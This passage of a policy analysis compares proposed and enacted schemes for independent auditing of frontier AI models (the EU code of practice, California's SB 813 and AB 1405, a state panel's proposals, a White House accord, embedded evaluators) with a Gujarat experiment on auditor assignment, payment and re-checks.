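The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the AI Act. Its safety chapter asks developers of the most advanced models to appoint independent outside evaluators, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or the developer has searched for a qualified evaluator and can't find one. The AI Act also lets the European Commission evaluate a model itself or appoint experts to do so, but nothing requires it to re-check a fixed share of evaluations.

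The code leaves developers much choice over methods. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) point out in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* that it calls for "state of the art" methods of estimating and modelling risk but doesn't define them, and that experts don't agree on what the state of the art is. If a developer can choose among several defensible methods after seeing the data, it has much the same freedom as one that runs four tests and reports the best result.

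#### California's audit laws

On 9 September 2026, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed two laws on AI auditors. SB 813 lets the state designate expert auditors as independent verification organisations. AB 1405 sets up a register of AI auditors with rules on their independence.

SB 813 explicitly allows the arrangement that failed in Gujarat. According to the text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), a verifier may take payment at market rates from the company it assesses, as long as the payment doesn't depend on the result. That stops a developer from paying a bonus for a pass, but not from hiring a different verifier next year. Audits are also voluntary under the law. If someone sues the developer, an audit that meets the law's standards is relevant evidence but doesn't settle the case.

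Earlier versions went further, but not always in ways that would have reduced bias. According to CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), one would have had courts presume that a developer had taken reasonable care if a private body had certified its model. This would have made a lenient certificate more valuable. A later version would have created a state commission and had the state develop safety standards. Legislators removed both on 24 August, and BSA, a software industry group that objected to third-party audits, welcomed the change.

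AB 1405 is stricter about personal ties. According to Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* (2026), auditors may not assess their own earlier work or assign anyone to the audit who, within the past 12 months, was responsible for its subject at the developer. They must describe the audit's limitations and keep their records for ten years. The state can investigate violations and remove an auditor from the register.

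These rules are sensible, but most resemble Gujarat's old system, which also used qualified, certified auditors and could disqualify them. Auditors there still filed false reports about 29% of the time. California's auditors may behave better, since they will get more public attention and possibly have more to lose. The laws don't provide for random assignment, a central fund, routine re-checks or pay for accuracy.

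They are also not fully in operation. Asianet Newsable's *California Governor Gavin Newsom Moves To Push Independent Oversight* (2026) gives 1 May 2027 as the deadline for publishing the criteria for verifiers and 1 December 2027 for key work on the register. Auditors don't have to register until 2029. However, Mondaq's *California Finalizes Next Wave Of State AI And Privacy Regulation* (2026) notes that California already has a law, SB 1119, signed in September, that requires operators of companion chatbots to have independent child-safety audits.

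#### Assigning auditors in California

In November 2026, four experts appointed by Newsom recommended changes that would bring California closer to the Gujarat experiment. Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* (2026) reports that they want independent testing to be compulsory. They also want the state to license auditors and revoke the licences of those that aren't independent enough, and they suggest that it consider assigning auditors instead of letting developers hire them. Random Length News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026) adds that the state, rather than the companies, would set the baseline standards.

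Gillian Hadfield, one of the four, had developed the idea of "regulatory markets", in which developers pay competing, government-licensed private regulators to oversee them. Assignment, which the panel suggested, would remove the part of that competition that most rewards leniency.

A METR employee, Rif Saurous, had given a reason for it the month before, when he told a California Senate hearing that auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with the labs so that the labs will keep working with them. METR has said that it doesn't take payment from AI companies for its evaluations, which suggests that a central fund wouldn't remove this pressure as long as labs could still decide which auditors to let in.

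Assigning auditors would give California only some of the Gujarat reforms. The panel also proposes a surcharge on the fees that AI companies pay auditors, so it evidently expects companies to keep paying them. A fixed fee that the state sets and collects could solve much of that problem. The panel's proposals were still only recommendations at the start of December, and legislators couldn't introduce bills based on them until they returned to Sacramento on 7 December.

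#### The White House accord and embedded evaluators

Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed an accord with President Trump on 29 September 2026. It is voluntary and covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). A voluntary accord gives the government no legal way to punish a company whose auditor is too lenient, and the companies would presumably choose the auditors. The accord therefore lacks at least those Gujarat features that require someone other than the companies to be in charge.

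Earlier that month, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had promised in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) to let third-party evaluators work inside the company. Sam Altman said OpenAI would do the same. This could do a lot to reduce selection. An evaluator who is there when a team abandons a test would know the test existed without a public register. She could also raise a concern before the release, whereas METR finished its review of Anthropic's research-automation claims months after the release.

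Embedding evaluators in a lab might make them more lenient, because they would eat lunch with the people whose work they judge and learn the developer's reasons for its decisions. Experiments on role-induced bias suggest that people can begin to favour a side in less than an hour. Rotating the evaluators would limit this, and so would having colleagues who have never visited the lab re-grade a sample of their evidence. Newsom's September order asked California officials to consider independent monitors inside AI labs, according to CBS News' *Newsom order forms California AI panel to study "kill switch" creation* (2026). A lab would find it harder to remove monitors if the law required them and the state assigned them.

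The table compares these schemes with the rules tested in Gujarat. "Presumably" marks an inference from the fact that a scheme is voluntary.

| Scheme | Who chooses the assessor? | Who pays? | Who re-checks? | Is pay tied to accuracy? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gujarat experiment | Random draw | Central pool, at a flat rate | Independent colleges, for 20% of readings | Yes, in the second year |
| Assurance levels | The developer, on standard terms | The developer, until someone finds a better model | A proposed auditor of auditors | No |
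| Compulsory insurance | The developer | The developer, through premiums | Nobody routinely | Indirectly, through claims |
| EU code of practice | The developer | Usually the developer | The Commission, if it decides to | No |
| SB 813 and AB 1405 | The developer, if it wants an audit | The developer | The state can investigate, but no routine re-tests | No |
| California panel's proposals | Possibly the state | Apparently the developer | The state can withdraw licences | No |
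| White House accord | Presumably the developer | Presumably the developer | No legally binding re-check | No |
| Embedded evaluators | Presumably the developer | Not settled by the pledge | Nobody routinely | No |

The proposed federal FRONTIER Act has the same weakness as California's laws, although its licensed verifiers would also report to federal overseers. Bommasani and colleagues noted in 2025 that legislators in Illinois and New York were also considering bills that would require annual third-party audits. Such a requirement would stop developers from skipping the audit, but not from choosing a lenient auditor.

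#### Could the Gujarat rules work with so few companies?

Gujarat had hundreds of plants and, in the first year, 42 audit firms. Only a handful of companies build the most capable AI models, and few organisations can test them properly. Random assignment among three evaluators would still prevent a developer from choosing the most lenient one, but each evaluator would expect to be assigned the same developer again soon and might go easy on it. A legal duty to give the assigned evaluator full access would give it less reason to do so.

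When an evaluator makes only a few assessments, a larger share of them also needs to be re-checked. If each false reading has an independent one in five chance of being re-checked, an auditor who files ten false readings will escape detection only about 11% of the time (0.8¹⁰). At the same rate, an AI evaluator that is too lenient in all three of its major assessments in a year would escape about 51% of the time (0.8³). But with so few assessments, a regulator could have a second team re-check part of every one.
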